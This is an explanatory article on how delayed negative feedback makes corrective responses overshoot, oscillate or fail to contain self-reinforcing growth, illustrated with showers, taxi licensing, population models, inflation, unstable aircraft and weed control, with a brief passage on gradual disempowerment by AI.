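# Delayed negative feedback, overshoot and the failure of slow corrective responses

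## Feedback, delay and how societies correct themselves

Negative feedback is a circular process in which a change sets off a response that reduces the change. It keeps the temperature of a heated room and the blood sugar of a healthy body steady. It also occurs in politics, as when tanneries make a river stink, the people who live downstream complain, the legislature restricts the tanneries, and the river clears. Negative feedback is delayed when the response takes effect some time after the change. Engineers have long known that such a delay can make a correction overshoot its target, swing back and forth around it, or fail altogether. Economists, political scientists and scholars of technology have used the idea to study what happens when a society reacts late to its own problems.

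### A shower with a long pipe

The usual teaching example is a shower, which the mathematician Chris Budd describes in *The shower equation* (2021). The water feels too cold, so the bather opens the hot tap. The hot water takes time to travel through the pipe, so the bather feels no change and opens the tap further. When the hot water arrives, it is far too hot. The bather turns the tap down, feels no difference for a while, and ends up cold again.

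The shower illustrates most of the subject's terms. A *stock* is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as the water in a tank or the carbon dioxide in the air, and a *flow* is the rate at which it changes. In the shower, the temperature acts as the stock, and its rise or fall per second is the flow. The *set point* is the state the response aims for, here a comfortable 38 degrees or so. The loop from skin to hand to tap to water is *balancing feedback*, a less misleading name for negative feedback, since "negative" here doesn't mean bad. *Response strength*, written *k*, is the amount of correction per unit of time for a given deviation. Engineers call it gain, which American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* explains as the amount of correction for an error of a given size. *Delay*, or lag, written τ, is the time between a change and when the response to it takes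 effect.

*Overshoot* means passing beyond the set point, or beyond a safe limit, before the correction takes hold. A pipe is only one possible cause. American Scientist describes a car whose cruise control adds up past shortfalls in speed and corrects for the total. If the car cannot hold 60 on a climb, the correction builds up, and the controller may compensate by taking the car down the far side at 80, when the extra speed is no longer needed.

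To see how much timing matters, suppose the water starts 16 degrees too cold, and with each turn of the tap the bather corrects for half the gap they feel at that moment. The cases in the table differ only in how often the bather turns the tap and how long the water takes to change.

| Bather turns the tap every | Water changes after | What the bather feels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 16, 8, 4, then 2 degrees too cold, and so on towards the set point |
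| 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 16 too cold, 12 too hot, 9 too cold, with ever smaller swings |
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 16 too cold, 20 too hot, 24 too cold, with ever larger swings |
| 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 16, 8, 4, then 2 degrees too cold, and so on towards the set point |

The pipe delay in the third row is five seconds longer than in the second, which is enough to make the temperature swings grow instead of dying away. (In a real bathroom, the boiler and the cold main would limit the swings.) The last row has the same twenty-second delay as the third but avoids this problem, because the bather waits to feel the result of one turn before making the next. Whether a delay is long therefore depends on how often someone makes corrections, and twenty seconds is long for someone who corrects every five. Budd reaches the same conclusion from a continuous version of the problem, in which the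 outcome depends on delay multiplied by response strength.

Knowing this does not make the task easy. O'Reilly's *World of Showers*, a textbook chapter on system dynamics, turns the shower into a computer game in which players adjust an imaginary tap and watch the temperature over time. The task looks straightforward, but players often overshoot and undershoot repeatedly.

The shower example leaves out *reinforcing feedback*, or positive feedback, a loop in which a change sets off a response that enlarges the change. This matters a great deal for societies. The shower water stays at the same temperature if left alone, but other processes feed on themselves. A debt accrues interest on its interest, each infected person infects others, and a fire spreads along its own edge. Such a process has a *growth rate*, *p*, and a *doubling time* equal to 0.693 divided by *p*.

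Suppose a grass fire doubles in area every ten minutes, and a crew can put out one hectare in that time. If the crew arrives when the fire covers half a hectare, it can put the fire out within ten minutes. If it arrives twenty minutes later, the fire covers two hectares and grows faster than the crew can put it out. Growth that the available correction can no longer reverse is called *runaway*. If the fire doubled every hour instead, it would grow from half a hectare to only about 0.63 hectares in the same twenty minutes, and the crew could still put it out easily.

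A late correction can therefore end in a smooth return to the set point, in *oscillation* (repeated swings around it, which may shrink or grow), or in runaway. Which happens depends on the delay relative to the speed of the process. A parliament that needs ten years to act may be quick enough for a problem that builds up over two centuries, but a health ministry that needs two weeks may be far too slow for an epidemic that doubles every three days, since cases multiply about 25-fold in that time.

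Public policy scholars also use the term "negative feedback" in a different sense, to describe how vetoes, committees and rival lobbies damp every push to change an existing policy. This loop keeps the policy steady, which can lengthen the delay in the separate loop through which policy is supposed to keep conditions in the world steady.

### From steering engines to societies

Feedback devices are much older than any theory of them. A float valve from Alexandria held water at a constant level in the third century BC, and James Watt fitted a governor to the steam engine in 1788 to keep its speed even. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical treatment of governors in 1868. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener did the most to extend the idea beyond engineering.

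During the Second World War, Wiener and Julian Bigelow worked on apparatus for aiming guns at aircraft by predicting where the plane would be. Both men came to think that feedback was central to voluntary action as well. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener starts with a ship's steering engine, which compares the positions of the wheel and tiller and moves the tiller to close the gap. If the feedback is delayed and "too brusque", the rudder overshoots. Each correction then overshoots further in the other direction, until the mechanism swings wildly and breaks down.

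Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients fail in this way when trying, for example, to pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth answered at once that patients with purpose tremor do, and that the condition often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. An opposite disorder, ataxia, was already known. Patients with ataxia cannot feel where the hand is, so they cannot perform the movement without some substitute such as sight. A loop can therefore fail because the signal is missing or because the response is excessive. Wiener and his colleagues named the new field cybernetics, after the Greek word for steersman, which is also the source of "governor" by way of Latin.

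Wiener was gloomy about society. He thought the body politic had an "extreme lack of efficient homeostatic processes", meaning processes that hold a system steady. He did not accept that free competition was one, and pointed to cycles of boom and failure. He thought small communities did better, because people there see suffering directly and an overreaching neighbour soon faces public disapproval. In large communities, he argued, the powerful can protect themselves through wealth, anonymity, libel law and, above all, control of the press and radio.

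Wiener worried that the people whom a correction would hurt own the means of reporting that it is needed. This problem has little to do with delay, and shortening the lag does not help much if someone is distorting the reports. He also thought that his friends' hopes of curing social ills with his methods were "false", because exact science had succeeded where the observer stands well apart from the thing observed. Wiener, one of the founders of control theory, advised against expecting much from applying it to politics.

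Economists were among the first to study delay in public policy rigorously. In two papers, published in 1954 and 1957, A. W. Phillips, a New Zealand engineer turned economist, treated the government as a controller trying to hold national output at a target. He let policy respond to the present shortfall, the accumulated shortfall and the speed at which the shortfall was changing. Each response has a counterpart in machinery, and the last tends to damp oscillation, as American Scientist notes. Phillips found that a sensible-looking rule could itself cause cycles once the model included realistic lags.

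Milton Friedman reached a related worry in the early 1950s by different reasoning. If changes in policy are timed badly enough, they add to the economy's swings instead of offsetting them. A government could then make employment less stable by trying to stabilise it. Friedman had to assume only that officials' measures took effect at the wrong time, not that the officials were foolish or corrupt. He also divided policy lags into parts, and his division became the standard one in economics.

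Karl Deutsch applied cybernetics to politics in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). Carradore, in *Cybernetics and Social Order*, counts Deutsch's work among the first completely cybernetic approaches to politics. Deutsch's central problem was steering. Powell (1985) bases a model of the United States Congress on Deutsch's ideas in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, and identifies a second problem alongside steering, the "creative intelligence function", which is the ability to invent and carry out fundamentally new policies when conditions are new.

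The comparison with the shower is weaker here because the bather already has a tap, while a legislature that meets an unfamiliar harm may have to design a remedy, persuade a majority to adopt it and find people who can carry it out. Unlike the fixed delay in a shower pipe, political delay therefore depends on how new the problem is and how many people must agree about it.

Powell's model belongs to system dynamics, the method that Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Forrester, an engineer, had worked on servomechanisms, machines that use feedback to correct their position. In *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) he simulated factories, warehouses and shops as stocks and flows with delays between them. A modest change in retail sales could cause large swings in factory output, because each firm in the chain responded to out-of-date orders. The managers' own ordering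 rules caused much of these swings.

Donella Meadows, who had worked with Forrester's group and was the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), later wrote a 1999 essay that ranks twelve places to intervene in a system, from most to least powerful. The length of delays relative to the rate of change comes ninth. She would have ranked it higher, but most delays are hard to shorten. A child's growth, for example, cannot be hurried. It is often easier to slow the rate of change so that the existing delays do less damage. A society facing a fast-growing problem can therefore try to correct it more quickly or slow its growth, and Meadows usually preferred slowing growth.

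### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this problem in technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they know, the technology has become embedded in the rest of society, and changing it is slow and expensive.

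His example of the motor car shows both halves. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission studied cars and judged that their most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Nobody could yet observe the effects of mass car ownership on cities, lungs and the climate. By the time people could, they had built suburbs, jobs and tax systems around the car, and millions of voters could not get to work without one.

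This is worse than a long delay alone. A bather who waits ten minutes to adjust the shower loses comfort but can still turn the tap as easily as in the first minute. In Collingridge's case, the response strength *k* falls during the delay τ, so a correction that would have been ample at the start may be too weak once everyone agrees that it is needed.

The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Governments took lead out of petrol and phased out the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, although industry depended heavily on both. People also foresee some harms early, which makes the first half of the dilemma much weaker in those cases. Collingridge still thought control was possible. Because he distrusted long-range forecasts, he advised societies to prefer technologies and arrangements in which mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo.

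### The question about AI

AI may weaken people's ability to correct the problems it causes. *Human influence* is people's power to shape what large social systems do through work, votes, spending and culture. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of that influence as AI replaces people step by step, without any sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who expect the feedback that now protects people to break down as the replacement proceeds. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario contains only reinforcing feedback and omits balancing feedback, such as organised opposition from the people who are losing out. But even if Jedlička is right that opposition will come, it needs time to form, win and change anything, and it relies on the same votes, work and spending that AI may be weakening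 in the meantime. If AI does weaken human influence, political correction may come too late for people to enforce it.

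## How delay turns correction into oscillation

In the shower, the outcome depends on the delay multiplied by the response strength. The same product matters for any process that holds its current value when left alone and that someone corrects using an out-of-date reading.

Suppose a city wants 1,000 taxis and has 1,100. The licensing board withdraws licences at a yearly rate of half the surplus, and issues new ones at the same rate when there are too few taxis. Taxis don't breed, so the surplus stays at 100 until the board acts. But the board works from an old count, because the figures take time to arrive. If *x*(*t*) is the surplus at time *t*, then

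*x*′(*t*) = −*k*·*x*(*t*−τ)

Here *x*′(*t*) is the rate at which the surplus changes, *k* is the response strength (0.5 per year) and *x*(*t*−τ) is the surplus τ years earlier. The minus sign makes this balancing feedback.

### Three regimes

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes how the behaviour changes as *k*τ increases. If *k*τ is at most 1/*e* (about 0.37), a steady surplus shrinks away without turning into a shortage. Between 1/*e* and π/2 (about 1.57), the process overshoots and swings around the set point, but the swings die out, while above π/2 they grow.

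The taxi board falls into a different regime for each of three delays:

| Delay | *k*τ | What happens to the surplus of 100 taxis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 | 53 too many after 1 year, 26 after 2 years, 6 after 4 years |
| 2 years | 1 | 50 too few after 4 years, 24 too many after 9 years, 11 too few after 13 years |
| 4 years | 2 | 150 too few after 6 years, 210 too many after 14 years, 290 too few after 21 years |

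With either of the longer delays, the city has exactly 1,000 taxis after two years, but the board doesn't know this. If its count is two years old, it still sees a surplus of 100 and goes on withdrawing licences for another two years as the old figures slowly improve. If its count is four years old, it withdraws licences at full speed until year four, when the city is already 100 taxis short.

The six-month delay does no harm here. The surplus falls a little faster than it would with no delay (to 53 after a year instead of 61), because the board is reacting to an older and larger surplus.

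### Where the limits come from

The π/2 limit takes only a few lines to derive. At the boundary between shrinking and growing swings, a swing keeps its size, so it has the form *x*(*t*) = cos(ω*t*), where ω sets how fast it repeats. Putting this into the equation gives

−ω·sin(ω*t*) = −*k*·cos(ω*t* − ωτ) = −*k*·[cos(ω*t*)·cos(ωτ) + sin(ω*t*)·sin(ωτ)]

The left side has no cos(ω*t*) term, so cos(ωτ) must be zero, which first happens at ωτ = π/2. Then sin(ωτ) = 1, and the remaining terms match only if ω = *k*, so *k*τ = π/2. One full swing takes 2π/ω, or 4τ.

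At this boundary, the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The board cuts the number of taxis fastest just as it falls past the target, because the board is responding to the last peak. It stops cutting only when it learns of the crossing, one delay later, when the shortage is at its worst.

Wang (2014) uses similarly elementary mathematics to derive the lower limit in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*. A return without swings has the form *e*^(−*mt*), where *m* is the rate at which the surplus fades. Substituting this into the equation gives *k*τ = *m*τ·*e*^(−*m*τ). The right side reaches its maximum, 1/*e*, when *m*τ = 1. If *k*τ is greater than 1/*e*, no value of *m* satisfies the equation, and the process has to swing.

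Plant roots offer a rough check on the rule that a swing lasts four delays. Thale cress roots often wave from side to side as they grow across a gel. A root senses a tilt within about a minute, but takes about two hours to set up the hormone difference that bends it back. Noronha, Kaneko and Fujimoto (2026), in *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots*, therefore expect a full swing to take about eight hours. At known growth speeds, the root would lengthen by 1.9 to 3.6 millimetres in that time.

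In their photographs, the most common length was about 4.0 millimetres on tilted plates and 4.3 on upright ones. They count this as support because the predicted range overlaps the margins of error. But both measurements are above the predicted range, and other researchers explain the waves partly by twisting. The comparison also does not test the π/2 limit, because that would require measuring the root's response strength separately.

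### Why a stronger response can make matters worse

When a board keeps missing its target and the delay is fixed, correcting more strongly is often a mistake. Suppose the delay is two years. With *k* = 0.5, the number of taxis swings but settles. If the board doubles *k* to 1, *k*τ rises to 2 and the swings grow.

Wang shows that the surplus fades fastest when *k*τ = 1/*e*, at a rate of 1/τ. For the two-year delay, this means *k* = 0.18 a year, at which the surplus eventually fades at 0.5 a year. If *k* is nearly tripled, to 0.5 a year, the swings fade at only about 0.16 a year, about a third as fast.

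Anyone who judged the two boards after two years would pick the wrong one. At that point the cautious board still has 63 taxis too many, while the brisk board has hit its target exactly. After eight years the cautious board has only 7 too many, but the brisk board's taxi numbers are rising again towards a surplus of 24.

The board can avoid this oscillation by responding more weakly, or by waiting to see the result of one change before making the next, like the bather in the previous section who turned the tap only every twenty seconds. Both remedies depend on the surplus staying at 100 in the meantime. If a problem grows by itself, as a fire or an epidemic does, waiting makes it worse.

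### Dead time and gradual lag

So far, the board has responded to a new surplus only after exactly τ years, and then in full. Engineers call this kind of delay *dead time*, and the shower pipe is an example.

Many delays are more gradual. A thermometer moved from cold water to hot starts rising at once, but it closes only a certain share of the remaining gap each second. This is a *first-order lag*. Suppose the board works from an estimate *y* that catches up with the true surplus *x* in this way, with an average lag of *T* years:

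*x*′ = −*k*·*y* and *y*′ = (*x* − *y*)/*T*

Combining the two gives *T*·*x*″ + *x*′ + *k*·*x* = 0, where *x*″ is the rate at which *x*′ changes. This is also the equation for a weight on a spring with friction. The middle term is the friction, and it remains however large *k* and *T* become. The process therefore always settles, though it may swing first. It swings only if *kT* is greater than 1/4, which agrees with the limit Haskovec reports for this kind of lag.

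With *k* = 0.5 and an average lag of four years, the city is 68 taxis short after 6 years, 21 over after 15 and 6 short after 25. A dead time of the same length produced a shortage of 150 followed by a surplus of 210. The swings are smaller under the gradual lag because some recent news always reaches the board, so it begins to ease off as soon as the surplus begins to fall.

This protection is weaker when several gradual lags follow one another. With two equal lags, the swings can grow once *k* times the total average delay exceeds 4. With three, the limit is about 2.7, and it approaches the 1.57 of pure dead time as more lags are added. *Stability Analysis of A Single-Species Model with Distributed Delay* (Al-Darabsah, 2023) finds a similar difference in a model of a population with a steady inflow of resources, where the population always settles with a single gradual lag but can start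 to cycle with two or three in a row.

Dead time is the worst pattern of delay for stability. Bernard (2009), in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops*, proves that if a loop is stable with a dead time of a given length, it is also stable with any other pattern of delay that has the same average. *Implementable state feedback for two-gene regulatory networks* (2026) likewise treats the dead-time limit as a lower bound for genes that respond with variable delays. This result is useful because people often know the average delay and little else. If *k* times the average delay is below π/2, the swings will die out whatever the pattern. More spread doesn't always make a loop more stable, however, and Bernard mentions counter-examples.

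Public institutions have both kinds of delay. A law that changes nothing until a fixed date, perhaps three years after parliament took up the problem, comes close to dead time. An inspectorate that steadily hires and trains staff after a scandal is closer to a gradual lag. A procedure that passes a file across many desks resembles a long chain of lags, and it can behave much like dead time even if each desk responds gradually.

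### From growing swings to steady cycles

The equation lets swings grow for ever, which no real process can do. A city cannot have fewer than zero taxis. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson published an equation in 1948 that shows what can happen instead. For a herd of *N* animals on land that can feed *M* of them, it reads

*N*′(*t*) = *p*·*N*(*t*)·[1 − *N*(*t*−τ)/*M*]

The growth rate *p* applies when the herd is small and food is plentiful. The bracketed term slows growth, but it depends on the size of the herd τ years ago, so the herd keeps growing for a while after it passes *M*.

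A small herd does grow by itself, but near *M* births and deaths almost cancel, and the surplus *x* = *N* − *M* approximately follows *x*′(*t*) = −*p*·*x*(*t*−τ). This is the taxi equation with *p* in place of *k*, so the herd settles if *p*τ is below π/2 and cycles if it is above.

Beyond the limit, the swings grow at first and then level off. When few animals are left, few can die each year, so the decline slows and the herd never reaches zero. Solving the equation numerically for *p*τ = 2 and *M* = 1,000 gives a steady cycle between about 70 and 2,900 animals, which could still be disastrous for the herd.

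The simple equation approximates the full one only near *M*, so a large shock might still set off lasting swings below the limit. In 1955 the mathematician E. M. Wright conjectured that it cannot. Researchers had confirmed this for values up to 1.5706, just below π/2, before *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) covered the remaining values. *A proof of Jones' conjecture* (2018) established that above π/2 there is exactly one slow cycle, in which the herd takes longer than the delay to cross *M* again. According to *Hopf bifurcation and period functions for Wright type delay differential equations* (2018), cycles start small at the limit, so going slightly over it brings mild swings rather than a sudden jump to violent ones.

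These results are exact for the equation, but the equation simplifies a great deal. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) points out that Hutchinson's model omits the food supply and that delayed equations of this kind do not always behave like the fuller systems they represent. A real herd might therefore cycle at a different delay, or not cycle at all.

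A limit on the response can also stop swings from growing. A root can bend only so fast, however far it has tilted. Noronha and colleagues tested four response curves in which large deviations produce a less than proportional correction. Above the π/2 limit, all four produced steady cycles, each typically lasting about four delays. In their main model, a very strong response led to irregular, chaotic movement. A yearly cap on how many licences the taxi board may change would have a similar stabilising effect.

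### A regulator that punishes on old information

Taxis behave the same way when the board's figures are out of date, but people who face a slow regulator may well change their behaviour. Itkin (2026) studies this case in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, using a mathematical model and computer simulations. Itkin is an independent researcher, and the paper contains no data on real institutions.

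In the model, a fraction *x* of a population behaves in a "radical" way, which pays better than conforming unless the institution punishes it. The institution punishes with a probability *h* that rises with the radical fraction it observed τ earlier:

*x*′(*t*) = *x*(*t*)·(1 − *x*(*t*))·[*a* − *C*·*h*(*x*(*t*−τ))]

Here *a* is the advantage of radical behaviour and *C* is the cost of being punished. The two balance at some fraction *x*₀, where the expected punishment cancels the advantage. Without delay, the population returns to *x*₀ after any small disturbance. With delay, small deviations from *x*₀ follow the taxi equation once more, and the critical delay is

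τ_c = π / (2·*C*·*x*₀·(1 − *x*₀)·*h*′(*x*₀))

The important term is *h*′(*x*₀), which measures how steeply punishment rises around the balance point. An institution that ignores a problem up to a threshold and then cracks down has a steep response, so a shorter delay is enough to make it oscillate. In Itkin's worked case the critical delay is about 0.47 time units. If the institution reacted half as sharply, the same formula would give about 0.88. A sharper reaction has the same effect as a larger *k* in the taxi board example. Itkin also proves that the swings stay bounded when the delay exceeds the critical value.

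Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities, over 500 time steps. Each agent chose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour, and the institution punished according to an alarm level that was some steps out of date. The agents came in three types:

- Fixed-policy agents chose at random with constant odds, whatever the institution did.
- Reactive agents followed a simple threshold rule based on the latest signals, and had no memory.
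- Q-learning agents kept a running estimate of how well each action had paid off in each situation, and mostly chose the best.

Itkin ran each combination 50 times and recorded how often it ended in "runaway", meaning that radicals exceeded 40 per cent of the population at some point in the second half of the run. These are large but bounded swings, unlike the runaway growth of the grass fire, and the average share of radicals over that half never rose above 30 per cent.

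| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Delay had the clearest effect on the reactive agents. Every run was stable without delay, and 90 per cent were stable with a delay of two steps, but with three steps 62 per cent ended in runaway. When the alarm was low, these agents all turned radical at once. By the time punishment arrived, they had driven the alarm up again, and the cycle repeated. The learning agents remembered earlier punishments, so they were slower to exploit each period of low alarm. Itkin concludes that the danger comes from reacting to outdated signals without memory, and that learning partly protects against it.

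Fixed-policy agents score zero because they ignore the institution, which leaves no feedback loop for a delay to disrupt. For the same reason, the institution cannot correct their behaviour. The share of radicals stays low only because Itkin set their odds of radical behaviour at 8 per cent.

The three types ranked in the same order when Itkin changed the 40 per cent threshold and when the agents were more densely connected, but the percentages were less robust. At a delay of 20 steps, the runaway rate for reactive agents ranged from 100 per cent with a threshold of 30 per cent to 64 per cent with a threshold of 50 per cent. The steps do not correspond to weeks or months, so a real regulator cannot use the simulation to work out how much delay is too much. Itkin also cites earlier work on a related class of models in which delay does not upset the balance.

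In a separate test with learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the runaway rate rose from 16 per cent for the gentlest response to 64 per cent for the sharpest. Itkin therefore advises institutions to respond gradually and shorten their delays, while admitting that gradual responses are slow to act. Giving the regulator its own ability to learn did not clearly help, as it still had to work from equally outdated information. At a delay of six steps, the runaway rate fell from 32 to 20 per cent, but with only 50 runs of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

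## How delay lets a self-reinforcing process escape correction

The taxi board could safely be cautious, because a surplus of 100 taxis stays at 100 until someone acts on it. A deviation in inflation may instead grow on its own. When prices rise faster than the central bank intends, workers and firms may come to expect this to continue and set wages and prices to match. When prices rise too slowly, lower expectations can reduce inflation further.

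Suppose that the gap *x* between actual inflation and the target doubles every year if the bank does nothing. The bank pushes against the gap in proportion to the figure from τ years ago. Then

*x*′(*t*) = *p*·*x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−τ)

The growth rate *p* is 0.693 a year here. If *p* were zero, this would be the taxi equation. A real economy is far more complicated, but the example keeps the important feature that the gap widens by itself in either direction.

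### The shrinking range of responses that work

Even without delay, *k* must be greater than *p*, or the gap grows faster than the bank pushes it back. Delay doesn't change this minimum, but it adds a maximum above which the swings grow.

A rough calculation shows when the two limits meet. If the gap changes slowly, the old reading *x*(*t*−τ) is roughly *x*(*t*) − τ·*x*′(*t*). Putting this into the equation gives

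(1 − *k*τ)·*x*′(*t*) = −(*k* − *p*)·*x*(*t*)

Since *k* has to be greater than *p*, the gap shrinks only if 1 − *k*τ is also positive. So *k* must be between *p* and 1/τ, which is possible only if the delay τ is shorter than 1/*p*, or 1.44 doubling times.

This limit on *p*τ is exact, although the maximum for *k* is only approximate. To find the true maximum, take a swing of constant size, as in the taxi derivation. The equation then requires *k*·cos(ωτ) = *p* and *k*·sin(ωτ) = ω. For a gap that doubles every year, the limits are:

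| Delay | *k* must be above | *k* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.69 | 5.8 |
| 6 months | 0.69 | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| 15 months | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 18 months | no value works | no value works |

Almost any vigorous response works when the delay is three months, but at fifteen months the bank has to set the strength of its response correctly to within about a tenth.

A gradual lag never made the taxi board's swings grow, but here it can. If the bank works from an estimate that follows the true gap with an average lag of *T* years, the equation becomes *T*·*x*″ + (1 − *pT*)·*x*′ + (*k* − *p*)·*x* = 0. The middle term is the friction that calmed the taxi board's swings, and growth reduces its coefficient from 1 to 1 − *pT*. Once *T* exceeds 1/*p*, the friction is negative and makes the swings larger, whatever *k* the bank chooses.

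### Why patience stops working

A taxi board with a long delay can always settle its numbers by responding more gently, but the bank can't do the same because its response, *k*, must stay above *p*. With a one-year delay and a cautious *k* of 0.5, the gap still doubles about every two years.

Waiting between corrections, the bather's other remedy, also fails. While the bank waits, a gap of one percentage point grows to two points after a year and four after two years, so a correction that matches the last reading is too small by the time it takes effect.

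The bank could still wait if it corrected for the gap it expected instead of the gap it last measured. Suppose the delay is three years and the last measured gap was one point. The bank calculates that the gap is now eight points and tries to remove all eight at once. If its correction is off by an eighth, a one-point gap remains, the same as before. If the error is any larger, each round leaves a bigger gap than the last.

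It is easy to misjudge how fast a gap is growing. If a one-point gap is expected to double every 12 months but actually doubles every 11, it reaches 9.7 points after three years, and a correction of the expected eight points leaves 1.7. With a six-month delay, the same mistake would leave less than 0.05 points.

### How far better rules can go

Besides correcting in proportion to the gap, the bank could respond to how fast the gap is widening, or combine readings from several years. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, worked out how much delay a large family of such rules, the linear time-invariant (LTI) ones, can tolerate. A rule is linear if doubling the gap doubles the response, and time-invariant if the same readings produce the same response whenever they arrive.

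They measure a rule by its *delay margin*, the limit below which it works at every delay without being adjusted. For a process that grows at rate *p*, they prove that no linear time-invariant rule has a delay margin greater than 2/*p*, or 2.89 doubling times. This is twice the limit for proportional correction.

The proof replaces the delay with a simpler distortion that, like a delay, shifts the timing of every swing without changing its size. As the distortion gets stronger, it eventually hides the growing part of the process completely from the controller. The controller cannot correct growth it cannot detect, so control must have failed by then. Middleton and Miller then show that a delay of at most 2/*p* shifts the timing by the same amount at the swing where control failed, so that delay also defeats the controller.

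Some correction rules can tolerate delays arbitrarily close to 2/*p*, provided that the process has only one growing part and the correction does not initially push the wrong way. For a process as simple as the inflation gap, such a rule responds to how fast the gap is changing as well as to its size. Middleton and Miller warn that their own controller, which comes close to the limit, may be too fragile for practical use. If the correction initially pushes the wrong way, the limit can be much lower.

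They also prove that there is no limit if the process holds its value when left alone, as the number of taxis does.

There are two important ways around the theorem. One is to vary the rule over time, as the bank did when it waited three years and then made one large correction. Middleton and Miller cite earlier proofs that rules which vary in a regular cycle can tolerate any delay. The other is to use knowledge of the delay. The theorem concerns a single rule that must work for every delay from zero upwards, but a bank that knows its figures are exactly three years old can predict the present gap from the old reading and its own actions since then.

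However, prediction can amplify measurement errors. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that with any linear time-invariant controller, an error in measurement grows in the worst case by a factor of at least *e*^(*p*τ). This factor is 2 for a delay of one doubling time, 8 for three and about 1,000 for ten. The same factor of 8 applied to the bank's three-year forecast. A better controller cannot remove it, because a disturbance just after the last reading keeps growing until the response to the next reading takes effect.

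### Short sticks and unstable aircraft

Leong and Doyle use the test of balancing a stick upright on the palm. A tilting stick falls faster the further it has tilted, and a short stick falls faster than a long one. With the 0.3-second delay they take as typical of human vision and movement, their formula gives a factor of about 2.6 for a 1.5-metre stick. A stick a quarter as long has half the doubling time, which raises the factor to about 6.7.

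Poor measurement makes the task even harder. Someone who can see only a point a third of the way up the longer stick faces an error factor about six times as large as someone who can see a point two-thirds of the way up. Reacting faster would not make up for this, because the factor would still be about 6 with no delay. Leong and Doyle invite readers to try these comparisons with an extendable pointer, but they report no measurements of their own.

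The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) used the same example in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture he gave in 1989. He could balance a long stick, but found a shorter one harder and a very short one impossible. He compared the stick with the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, a small change in the aircraft's pitch would double in about 0.12 seconds, as would the tilt of a stick one foot long. Stein did not expect a pilot to control the aircraft for long under these conditions without a computer.

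Several teams tried to design a controller for the X-29 aircraft that met the usual military safety margins, and all of them failed. Stein shows that no controller could have succeeded, because the aircraft's structure and computers could not respond fast enough. His rule of thumb is that control equipment should work accurately at frequencies at least ten times the growth rate of the instability, and the X-29's equipment reached a little under seven times. The aircraft's sponsors let it fly under a special exemption, and it completed 374 test flights without incident.

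Stein also warns that such systems are stable "only locally". Every real response has a maximum strength. Near the set point, the controller needs only part of it, but a large enough disturbance requires more than the maximum, and the process escapes. Ma (1991), in *Unstabilizability of Linear Unstable Systems with Input Limits*, proves that no method of control can avoid this for a linear process that grows by itself. Measurement errors make the problem worse because the controller also uses some of its strength responding to them. Skogestad, Havre and Larsson (2002), in *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants*, point out that responding to these errors may by itself require more than the maximum.

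The Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989 and again in 1993, because its control surfaces could not move as fast as its controller required. Stein also applies the idea to the Chernobyl reactor, where operators had switched off automatic shutdown circuits before a test. When the power began to rise, the control system inserted the available control rods at full speed, but they were too weak and too slow to stop the rise once it had begun. Later investigators also blamed the design of the rods, whose graphite tips briefly strengthened the reaction as they went in.

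### The latest start

When a response has a fixed maximum strength, a short calculation gives the last moment at which it can still succeed. Suppose a weed covers *x*₀ = 1 hectare of a lake and doubles its area every year. A dredger can clear *U* hectares a year, but it arrives only after τ years. By then the weed covers *x*₀·*e*^(*p*τ) hectares. From that moment on,

*x*′(*t*) = *p*·*x*(*t*) − *U*

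The weed shrinks only if the dredger clears it faster than it grows, which means that *x* must be below *U*/*p*. Recovery therefore requires

*x*₀·*e*^(*p*τ) < *U*/*p*, or τ < (1/*p*)·ln[*U*/(*p*·*x*₀)]

If the dredger can clear 11.1 hectares a year, *U*/*p* is 16 hectares. The weed needs four doublings to grow from 1 hectare to 16, so the latest the dredger can start is after four years. The table shows the effect of starting closer to that limit.

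| Dredger arrives after | Weed at that time | Time needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 hectares | 5 months |
| 3 years | 8 hectares | 1 year |
| 3.5 years | 11.3 hectares | 1 year 9 months |
| 3.9 years | 14.9 hectares | 3 years 11 months |
| 4 years | 16 hectares | the weed stays at 16 hectares |
| 4.1 years | 17.1 hectares | the weed keeps spreading |

The weed's size changes little between year 3.9 and year 4.1, but the outcome is completely different. For the grass fire in the first section, the corresponding limit is 1.44 hectares. A half-hectare fire reaches that size in just over 15 minutes, so a crew that arrived after 20 minutes was too late.

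Slowing the weed's growth helps much more than adding dredgers. A second dredger doubles *U* but moves the latest start only from four years to five, the same benefit as starting one year earlier. Ten dredgers would move it to about 7.3 years. If the weed took two years to double, a single dredger could arrive as late as ten years after the start, because each doubling would take longer and the dredger could also cope with twice the area. This supports Meadows's preference for slowing growth over speeding up the response.

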